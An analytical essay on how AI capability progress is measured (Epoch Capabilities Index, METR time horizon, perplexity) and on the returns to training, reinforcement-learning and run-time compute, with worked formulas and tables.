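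The frontier has stayed close to the steeper line since then, after a brief lag. In mid-August the record was the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 set in June, two points below the line. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 in September, level with the line, according to *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's staff page for the statistician who leads work on the index. If extended, the line reaches about 169 at the start of December, and Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record runs from 165 to 175. Epoch AI refits everything as new results arrive, which can move older scores by a point or so. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for example, rose from 161.1 on 1 September to 162 two weeks later.

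The size of the acceleration depends on how an analyst divides the models. Splitting them into reasoning and non-reasoning models makes the newer trend more than twice as steep as the older one. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, looked for a single date at which the whole frontier changed speed and found a 90% acceleration in April 2024. METR's time horizon accelerated by less, about 40%, in October of that year.

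### Time horizon

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take people two hours. The horizon measures human working time, not how long the model takes. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

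The formula is almost the same as the one behind the ECI, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But METR reports h rather than log h. On METR's tasks, solving another 6% of the set corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in the number of tasks solved appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

Ho and colleagues tested how closely the two measures agree. They took about 60% of the models that METR had measured and fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, then checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise, the median explained 62%. With the horizon in minutes, the fitted relation is:

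horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The capability scores C are on the paper's original scale, where the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. The last column below shows the formula's results for five well-known models.

| Model | Release | Capability (C) | Horizon implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | 7 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
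| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 108 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, capability rose by 0.17 and the horizon by about 3 minutes. From o3 to GPT-5, capability rose by slightly less, 0.14, but the horizon rose by 73 minutes. A chart of capability (the third column) shows fairly steady gains, while a chart of the horizon (the fourth) curves sharply upward. A steady capability gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 every year, which means it doubles about every four months.

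METR's time horizon gives strange results if each extra minute counts as an equal gain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, at 719. The 426-minute increase is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so one minor release would count as a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. On the ECI, the gain from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was 5 points, or about four months of progress at the current rate.

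### From logarithmic to superlinear returns

The choice between these scales can reverse the answer about returns. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. Recent growth rates imply about 6 ECI points for each doubling of training compute, which corresponds to about 1.2 doublings of the horizon. Returns to compute are therefore logarithmic when measured by the index but superlinear when measured by the horizon, which follows a power law with an exponent of about 1.2.

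Neither figure excludes the gains from better algorithms. Correcting for those gains would not remove the contradiction between the figures, because the two scales are related exponentially. A smaller correction to the yearly growth rates could still bring the exponent below 1, which would make the returns on the horizon sublinear as well.

Analysts often avoid the question of scale by taking logarithms first. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, for example, uses the logarithm of METR's time horizon to put progress on an approximately linear scale. That is a reasonable way to look for a change of speed, but it can't also be evidence that progress is linear, because the transformation was chosen to make it so.

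### Bounded and unbounded measures

In a July 2026 workshop paper, Fogelson and colleagues work out what the choice of scale implies for a developer on a fixed budget and one whose spending grows several-fold every year. The fixed budget still buys more effective compute each year, because chips and algorithms improve. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of a each year for the smaller developer and b for the larger, with b greater than a. The larger developer's extra spending accounts for the gap between their scores.

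If the measure has a maximum, the gap eventually vanishes because both developers keep improving towards the same limit, though the larger one gets there sooner. If the measure has no maximum, the gap vanishes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The threshold comes from taking logarithms twice. After t years, the logarithms of the two developers' compute have grown by t × log a and t × log b, so the gap between them keeps widening. Taking logarithms again gives log t + log(log a) and log t + log(log b), and the log t terms cancel to leave a constant gap. The gap therefore stays the same on a measure that grows as the log log of compute, and widens on any measure that grows faster, including a plain logarithm. Log log growth is extremely slow. Squaring the amount of compute, from 10^25 operations to 10^50, raises its log log by only about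 0.7.

An invented example shows both outcomes. The small spender's compute quadruples every year, and the large spender's grows sixteenfold. Every four doublings of compute halve the benchmark score's remaining distance to 100%, and each doubling adds 5 points to an index with no maximum.

| Year | Small spender's benchmark score | Large spender's benchmark score | Gap on the benchmark (points) | Gap on the index (points) |
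|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 50% | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25 | 20 |
| 4 | 75% | 94% | 19 | 40 |
| 8 | 94% | 99.6% | 6 | 80 |
| 16 | 99.6% | just under 100% | 0.4 | 160 |

The gap on the benchmark widens before it closes. Fogelson and colleagues stress that any gap on a bounded measure behaves this way, so their theorem does not predict who will be ahead in the next few years. They also assume that the smaller developer benefits from general progress. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, the smaller one catches up more slowly, but it still catches up as long as some progress reaches it.

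The right measure depends on what someone wants from the model. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes within each stretch. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable rate of failure. The first engineer's measure, success within a fixed stretch, can't exceed 100%, while the second's, task length, has no obvious limit.

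The same improvement in a model looks very different depending on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and the model fails each one with probability ε. The longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps.

| Errors per step | Success on a 69-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 93% | 693 steps |
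| 0.01% | 99.3% | 6,931 steps |

An engineer who checks often gains 43 percentage points from the first tenfold cut in errors and 6 from the next, and will soon stop paying for better models. For an engineer who delegates long tasks, each tenfold cut multiplies the benefit by ten. If each cut requires multiplying compute by the same factor, returns to compute diminish sharply for the first engineer and follow a power law for the second.

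### Are the steps on any scale really equal?

A deeper objection is that none of these scales has meaningful intervals at all, so a question about the shape of returns to "capability" has no answer. The ECI is a good target, because it is the most careful attempt. Its equal steps come from the S-shaped curve that its designers assumed. Define a new quantity X that doubles with every 5 index points, and treat each benchmark's difficulty the same way to get K. The formula for a score then becomes:

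score = X^β ÷ (X^β + K^β)

where β is the old slope multiplied by about 7.2. This predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. Yet while the index climbs 14 points a year in a straight line, X multiplies by 7. No amount of benchmark data could favour one version over the other. It is the relation between Elo and Bradley-Terry strength over again, and the ECI's designers picked the logarithmic member of the pair.

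Part of the acceleration in 2024 may also be a product of the newer tests. Benchmark makers design tests that separate current models, and they drop tests that every model passes. In the ECI's data, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier benchmarks. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The fit assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, and it can tell a steeper test from a faster-improving model only if that is true. There is no strong reason why chess puzzles and science questions should have curves of the same shape.

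METR's task set has a similar division. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are short software actions, and most of the rest come from a collection of longer tasks. The trend steepens at about the point where models move from the first group to the second. The April 2026 report found strong evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a single test with the same make-up for old and new models.

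One objection to time horizon is that the time people need grows multiplicatively as tasks get harder for them, so a steady gain in skill also lets a person take on tasks many times longer. The exponential growth in AI's time horizon may therefore reflect how much humans slow down on hard problems rather than how fast AI improves.

Models that do well on tests are also not necessarily good at the work the tests are meant to measure. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A single score may also hide large differences between abilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four abilities and adds human test-takers. Models had surpassed every group of humans on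 scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles.

A scale can be useful even if it isn't the one natural scale for capability. The ECI uses no information about release dates or compute, yet its frontier rises in a straight line over time and tracks the logarithm of a measure that METR built separately. Replacing the logistic curve with another S-shaped one would shift individual scores but should leave the overall trend much the same. A smooth change of scale can bend a line but can't make its slope change abruptly at a particular date, so the 2024 acceleration must come from a real change in the models or the tests. This supports using the index to compare rates of progress, but it doesn't show that a one-point gain at 160 is equal to a one-point gain at 130.

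A better approach is to measure a quantity that someone cares about instead of looking for the true scale. Hours of work, dollars and solved problems are all meaningful outside a test. Whether returns are linear or sublinear in any of these units is a factual question, even if it isn't one for general capability. Fogelson and colleagues similarly advise analysts to choose measures according to how people use the capability. The drawback is that this approach gives no single answer for AI as a whole, which seems acceptable because nobody has yet produced a scale that could support one.

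### Predicting text

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which doesn't rely on benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. The measure predates chatbots, and scaling laws use its natural logarithm, called loss. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of 2.7, so the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

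Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. To start, he published OpenAI's own figures, which come from a fixed sample of company code kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been posing for over a year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

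Perplexity has one advantage for measuring returns, since researchers can test weak and strong models on the same held-out text and don't have to keep replacing the test. But equal reductions in perplexity don't represent equal gains in ability. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Mint's *Explained* reproduces a list of the measure's weaknesses in which Pachocki says that progress will appear to slow near the floor, while each smaller reduction in loss brings a larger leap in ability.

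Fogelson and colleagues use a calculation that shows why this could happen. If answering a question takes T tokens and the model's loss is L above the floor, its chance of getting every token right is roughly e^(−L × T). For a 100-token answer, cutting L from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the chance from 14% to 37%, and removing the last 0.01 would raise it to 100%. Real answers don't depend on every token, and errors aren't independent, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. A model judged only by its loss would seem to show severely diminishing returns just when its answers were improving most.

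Perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pre-training, including the step-by-step reasoning behind most of the recent gains. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On the ECI, GPT-5.2 is 27 points higher. An analyst using perplexity would therefore find that OpenAI's research spending over those years produced almost no gain, while one using the ECI would find a large gain. The chart then falls steeply in 2026. Toby Ord worries that its shape may be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because the sample of held-out data is small. OpenAI also changed the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so loss per token isn't strictly comparable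 across that change.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief said that perplexity scores from different labs are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers said that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

A company could also stay within a limit set on perplexity alone while its models kept advancing. In the list that Mint reproduces, Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers after pre-training, can also make it much better at mathematics without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

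## What does more training compute buy?

Loss is the measure on which the effect of training compute is clearest. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell smoothly as compute rose, following a power law:

loss = k × C^(−0.05)

Here C is training compute and k is a constant. The exponent is so small that halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Toby Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that the original chart hides this. Both axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI cropped them to fit the data. Compute rises a millionfold across the chart, while the loss falls only from 6 to 3.

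Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in 2022, in a study that researchers call Chinchilla after its model. Cunningham and colleagues still treat it as the basic account of how data and compute determine loss in pre-training. In this version, only the loss above the floor that unpredictable text imposes follows a power law:

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

A is a constant, and α is about 0.15. With that exponent, halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute, according to Fogelson and colleagues.

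Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that each halving of the error takes a million times the compute. The two figures differ because Ord's is for the whole loss under the 2020 law, rather than only the part above the floor. If a model's loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, ninety times the compute would halve the 0.3 above the floor and bring the loss to 1.85, a fall of only 7.5%. No amount of compute would bring it to 1.0, half its starting value. Ord also observes that the 2022 curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, and takes this to mean that scaling is even worse than the 2020 law implied. But a floor alone would produce that bend, so it is weak evidence about how quickly the avoidable errors disappear.

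### From loss to correct answers

By the calculation of Fogelson and colleagues, a model whose loss is L above the floor completes a task of T steps with a probability of about e^(−L × T), if errors are independent. Replacing L with the power law gives:

accuracy = exp(−A × T × C^(−α))

When errors are rare, the failure rate is approximately L × T, so halving it requires halving L. That takes 2^(1/α), or about 90, times the compute, and cutting failures tenfold would take about three million times the compute. Suppose a $100 million training run produces a model that fails 2% of the time. At constant prices, reaching a 1% failure rate would cost $9 billion, and reaching 0.5% would cost $810 billion. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a 90-fold increase takes about 2.8 years.

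The table below applies the formula to a task on which the first model succeeds 2% of the time.

| Compute, relative to the first model | Accuracy | Points gained from the last 100-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | |
| 100 | 14% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 38% | 24 |
| 1 million | 62% | 24 |
| 100 million | 79% | 17 |
| 10 billion | 89% | 10 |

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, these scores form an S-curve. The curve is flat at the bottom because weak models almost always fail somewhere in the chain, so removing some of their errors rarely changes the result. It is flat at the top because strong models have few failures left to remove. It is steepest at an accuracy of about 37%, where a tenfold increase in compute adds about 13 points. The number of steps, T, doesn't affect this slope, but doubling T moves the curve to the right, so the model needs 90 times the compute to reach the same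 accuracy.

Real tests have similar slopes. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions, and about 17 on MATH Level 5, which has competition problems. Below 10^24 operations, most models did little better on GPQA Diamond than random guessing. CSET's old projection for computer programs follows the top of an S-curve. In it, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate from about 65% to 75%, and the next tenfold increase added only 5 points.

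However, the formula understates how fast models have improved. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much training compute, for which the formula predicts a score of about 65%, but it scored 86.4%. Better data and training methods probably explain much of the difference. The assumption of independent errors may also contribute, because a model that gets one step wrong can sometimes correct itself later.

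### Ord's scaling paradox

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. One panel plots accuracy against training compute, and the other plots it against compute at run time. The points in both lie close to a straight line, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor. Ord's "scaling paradox" is that OpenAI presented the chart as good news although it shows steeply diminishing returns.

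OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but a later version showed that each panel covers a 100-fold range. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads the training panel as a rise from about 33% to 66%, or about 5 percentage points for each doubling of compute. Computer scientists usually take it as a bad sign when a method needs exponentially more resources to make steady gains, because trying every possible answer scales the same way.

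Ord makes the same complaint about the GPT series. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most activities, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Ord accepts that algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, but argues that this only lowers the compute curve by a constant factor and leaves it as steep as before.

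According to Ord, the scaling laws impressed people at the AI companies because there was so much room to spend more. A large company could afford to train a model with a thousand times the compute of the largest existing run, and the possible benefits were enormous. Each new model can therefore be worth building even when returns diminish sharply.

A second reply is that measuring percent correct makes the returns look worse than they are, and Ord agrees that the straight lines are presumably the middle of an S-curve. Over the same 100-fold increase in compute, the error rate halved, from 67% to 34%, and the odds of a correct answer roughly quadrupled, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. Returns on that scale are better than logarithmic but still clearly sublinear, so changing the scale weakens Ord's point but doesn't refute it.

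Later research also challenges the claim that better algorithms leave the steepness unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that pre-training algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. According to Fogelson and colleagues, much of this progress raises the exponent of the scaling law. With a higher exponent, each halving of the error takes a smaller multiple of compute. If α rose from 0.15 to 0.20, the multiple would fall from 90 to 32.

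Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also replies to Ord, arguing that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Like Sam Altman's argument from falling prices, this tells us little about the cost of the next advance at the frontier. Another reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that logarithmic returns might not matter if capability has thresholds. A $100,000 query that solves an open research problem could be worth far more than a thousand $100 queries that don't. The post leaves open whether such thresholds exist.

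The AIME can no longer settle whether progress is linear or sublinear in spending, because models already score close to its maximum. OpenAI's o3 reached about 88% on one version by April 2025. According to Epoch AI, the small model GPT-5 mini, at a medium setting, scored 78% on a mock version in August 2025 but only 19% on FrontierMath.

### Training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI has no maximum, so it doesn't level off the way scores on a single test do near the top. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). That is about 4.5 points per doubling and 15 per tenfold increase, so returns on the index are logarithmic.

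The estimate is the slope of a straight line that Cunningham and colleagues fitted to index scores against the logarithm of training compute, using Epoch AI's data on many models. They note that the relationship has been close to linear over many orders of magnitude. But the line is least reliable for the newest and most capable models, because companies have published little about training compute since 2024. A commenter on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* wrote that figures are much scarcer for closed models, whose weights aren't released, especially recent ones. Denain left out o1 and many other top performers for the same reason. The fit therefore depends heavily on older models and models with public weights, while the recent acceleration in the index came from closed reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues also made their estimate before Epoch AI changed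 the index's statistical method in November 2026.

A more serious problem is that newer models are usually trained with both more compute and better methods. A line fitted to models of different ages measures the combined effect, so 6.5 probably overestimates the effect of compute alone.

Ho and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of compute by comparing models within each of three Meta families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Models in a family differ in size but share the same data and algorithms, so differences in their capability should come almost entirely from compute. On the paper's original scale, an e-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in compute raised capability by 0.18 in the first family, 0.20 in the second and 0.12 in the third, for an average of 0.168.

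These numbers need converting to the ECI scale before they can be compared with 6.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on the original scale and 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 2.65 and 150, so one original unit equals about 23.8 ECI points. This conversion is rough, but it works fairly well for models not used to derive it. It puts GPT-4 at 125 and o3 at 146.7, compared with 126.2 and 147.1 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

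After conversion, the LLaMA average is about 4 index points per e-fold, or 2.8 per doubling, which is around 60% of the pooled estimate. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and that about 0.30 of this would have happened with no increase in compute. On those figures, compute supplied a little under half of the gain. That share is very uncertain, because the gain without more compute could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

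The return may also fall as models get larger, even on the index. In Epoch AI's September data, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scores 15 points above the 7-billion one, for about ten times the compute. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added 10 points for about nine times the compute, but going from 70 billion to 405 billion added only 3.5 points for about six times the compute, or less than 5 points per tenfold increase. This pattern could be due to chance, because the scores are uncertain. The 90% interval for the 8-billion model alone runs from 104 to 121.

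### From index points to time horizon

Ho and colleagues' formula for time horizon, exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C now stands for capability, converts the same returns into hours of human work. An e-fold increase in compute adds 6.5 index points, or about 0.273 on the original scale. Multiplying by 3.69 gives 1.0, so the time horizon also increases e-fold. The horizon therefore grows in proportion to compute, and doubling compute doubles the length of task that a model can complete.

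This rough result depends on three fits, each with its own error. One flaw is that Epoch AI originally set the index's 150 mark to GPT-5 at its medium setting, but the 2.65 figure is for its high setting. If the figure for the medium setting were 0.05 lower, the exponent would be 0.95. The rule of thumb from the index's launch, that 5 points correspond to a doubling of the horizon, gives an exponent of 0.9.

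The table repeats the calculation for the estimates within model families.

| Source of the slope | ECI points per doubling of compute | ECI points per tenfold increase | Exponent for time horizon | Effect of doubling compute on time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models together | 4.5 | 15 | 1.0 | 2.0 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 3.3 | 11 | 0.7 | 1.7 times |
| LLaMA | 3.0 | 10 | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 2.0 | 7 | 0.4 | 1.4 times |
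| Average of the three families | 2.8 | 9 | 0.6 | 1.5 times |

In the first row, returns are logarithmic on the index and linear on the time horizon, although the models and compute are the same. If compute alone is responsible for only the share of progress shown in the lower rows, returns are sublinear on both scales, but still much better than logarithmic on the time horizon.

Parker Whitfill and colleagues examined the relationship more directly in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). According to Fogelson and colleagues, Whitfill's group also found a power law but inferred some of the horizons from benchmark scores. The paper is therefore only a partly independent check on a conversion that starts from benchmarks.

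Growth rates are another way to check the exponent. METR's data suggested that the time horizon doubled every seven months until 2024 and every four months afterwards, which is 3.3-fold and eightfold growth a year. Training compute grew about fivefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of time-horizon growth by the logarithm of compute growth gives exponents of 0.7 for the earlier period and 1.3 for the later one, if all the gains are attributed to compute. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that algorithms also improved about 3.5-fold a year. Effective compute would then have grown 17.5-fold a year, which lowers the exponents to 0.4 and 0.7, close to the estimates from the LLaMA families.

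The chain-of-steps theory predicts much worse returns than any of these. In that theory, the time horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so if errors fall as C^(−0.15), the horizon grows as C^0.15 and each doubling takes 90 times the compute. But horizons have doubled several times a year. Either agents recover from many of their mistakes, or most of the reduction in errors came from something other than the amount of pre-training. Both explanations are plausible, and in either case the scaling law for loss is a poor guide to the length of task a new model can complete.

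### Reinforcement learning

The training panel of the o1 chart shows reinforcement learning rather than pre-training. Less is known about the returns to reinforcement learning because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, its scaling laws remain largely unpublished. A review of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the paper as the first structured attempt to fill this gap. The reviewer complains that training frameworks differ in so many small ways that researchers often publish conflicting results. The best earlier work, Nvidia's ProRL study, included some long training runs but didn't examine how different methods scale.

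Ord estimated the returns to reinforcement-learning compute from the little data that companies have disclosed. OpenAI's launch video for o3 shows that accuracy on a version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as this compute grew 10,000-fold, roughly the same slope as in the o1 chart. Ord found that a 10,000-fold increase typically raised a score from 20% to 80%, and that using 100 times as much compute at run time had the same effect. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore improves scores about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

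Ord then compares this with pre-training, where each new GPT generation used about 100 times the compute of the last. Two earlier studies, one on board games, suggested that such an increase helps about as much as using 1,000 times the run-time compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as run time, matching one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Ord attributes this inefficiency to how little the model learns from each attempt. In pre-training it learns something from every token, whereas a long reinforcement-learning attempt may end in a single right-or-wrong signal. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation.

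Despite this, reinforcement learning was good value at first, because companies had been spending almost nothing on it. In the table, pre-training compute is fixed at 1 and reinforcement-learning compute rises tenfold with each row.

| Reinforcement-learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
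| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same improvement, the first raises total training compute by 9%, while the last multiplies it by more than nine. Returns measured against total training compute would therefore have risen sharply when companies began using reinforcement learning heavily, then fallen back. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 its model Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. A further millionfold increase from there would mean replacing every chip in xAI's 200,000-chip data centre with five data centres of the same size.

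The evidence behind the millionfold figure is thin, as Epoch AI points out in its reply to Ord. The training curves come from one company and one kind of mathematics contest. Ord also notes that GPT-5 matches o3 on two other tests with about a third as many tokens. That would fit a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't said how much it used. The comparison with pre-training depends on studies of older systems doing different tasks.

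Raw scores suggest a smaller gap. On the AIME, o1 and o3 gained about 16 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, close to the 17 points that Denain found for pre-training on MATH Level 5. This shows how much Ord's conclusion depends on the intermediate steps, but not that the two kinds of training are equally efficient, because the tests differ in difficulty and Denain's figure includes the benefit of better methods. Mathematics is also a favourable case for reinforcement learning, because a program can check the answers.

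### Have returns changed in 2026?

The frontier of the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024, when Epoch AI dates an acceleration to 15 points a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, the gain per doubling of compute rose from 3.4 to 6.5 points, before any correction for better algorithms. Reinforcement learning started from a low base, which could explain a temporary rise of this kind.

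In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from scaling reinforcement learning by another 10 or 100 times, and then the end of cheap gains. This implied that the index's rise would soon fade, but so far it hasn't slowed. The frontier gained about 13 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and about 16 in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, nearly the same pace.

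Returns to compute could be falling even if progress over time is steady, because companies may have increased their compute faster than before. Without compute figures for the 2026 models, outsiders can't tell whether each doubling of compute produced more or less progress than it did in 2024.

The source of the gains may have changed, however. Ord described pre-training as having stalled before reasoning models arrived, and the long flat stretch in OpenAI's perplexity figures supports this. Perplexity mainly reflects pre-training, so its steep fall in 2026 suggests that pre-training is contributing again, unless the fall is a measurement artefact, as Ord worries. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better data or algorithms.

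## What does more computation at run time buy?

A user of a trained model can spend more compute on a single task in three main ways. The model can reason for longer before it answers, writing more tokens. It can make many separate attempts while a checker looks for one that works. Or several copies of a model can divide the work, with one planning, another writing code and others reviewing the results.

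### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a checker recognises a correct answer. The chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose each attempt costs $5 and independently has a probability p of 2% of succeeding. Ten attempts cost $50 and give an 18% chance of at least one success. A hundred attempts cost $500 and raise that chance to 87%. The next hundred cost another $500 and add only 12 percentage points.

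Stopping at the first success costs $250 on average, the cost of one attempt divided by p. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure capability against cost, calls this the cost-of-pass. A developer with many such problems, who moves on as soon as the model solves one, gets twice as many solutions by doubling the budget. Returns are then linear, even though the chance of solving any single problem levels off as spending on it grows.

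Benchmarks mix problems of very different difficulty, which slows the gains from extra attempts. Early attempts solve the easy problems, so later ones go to problems where success is rare. The table shows an invented benchmark with four equal groups of problems.

| Attempts per problem | Group with p = 50% | p = 5% | p = 0.5% | p = 0.05% | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 14% |
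| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 85% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 22 to 25 points, so returns on the whole benchmark are logarithmic. The run-time panel of OpenAI's o1 chart, which Ord discusses in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, also shows logarithmic returns.

On a single problem, doubling the attempts squares the chance of failure, for example from 10% to 1%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the general rule by averaging the formula over every problem's p. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1 ÷ (k + 1), so doubling the attempts roughly halves it. A benchmark with many nearly impossible problems improves more slowly. If the number of problems with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(b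 − 1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). With b at 0.3, halving it takes about ten times as many attempts.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that when small language models repeatedly attempted 128 competition mathematics problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, but the average over all problems followed a power law. In a similar experiment on getting models to break their safety rules, one model had no long tail of very hard cases, and its average did not follow a power law. This is fairly good evidence that the long tail of hard cases produces the power law.

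Letting a model make more attempts can greatly increase the share of problems it solves. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model attempted the software repairs in SWE-bench Lite up to 250 times each. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling of attempts. If every repair had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. AlphaCode, an older programming system, needed far more attempts. According to research quoted by METR, it solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

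The gains from generating more answers depend on the checker. Brown and colleagues found that without an automatic checker, the usual ways of choosing among answers stop improving after several hundred attempts. On hard problems, even a good checker can let through many wrong answers. If 1% of a model's answers are correct, and the checker accepts all of those plus 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. A program that verifies formal proofs makes almost no such mistakes, so generating and checking many answers suits mathematics better than fields where an expert has to judge each one.

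### Longer runs and teams

A model in one long run can use its partial results and abandon ideas that failed, whereas independent attempts can't build on each other. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they learned whether each answer was correct.

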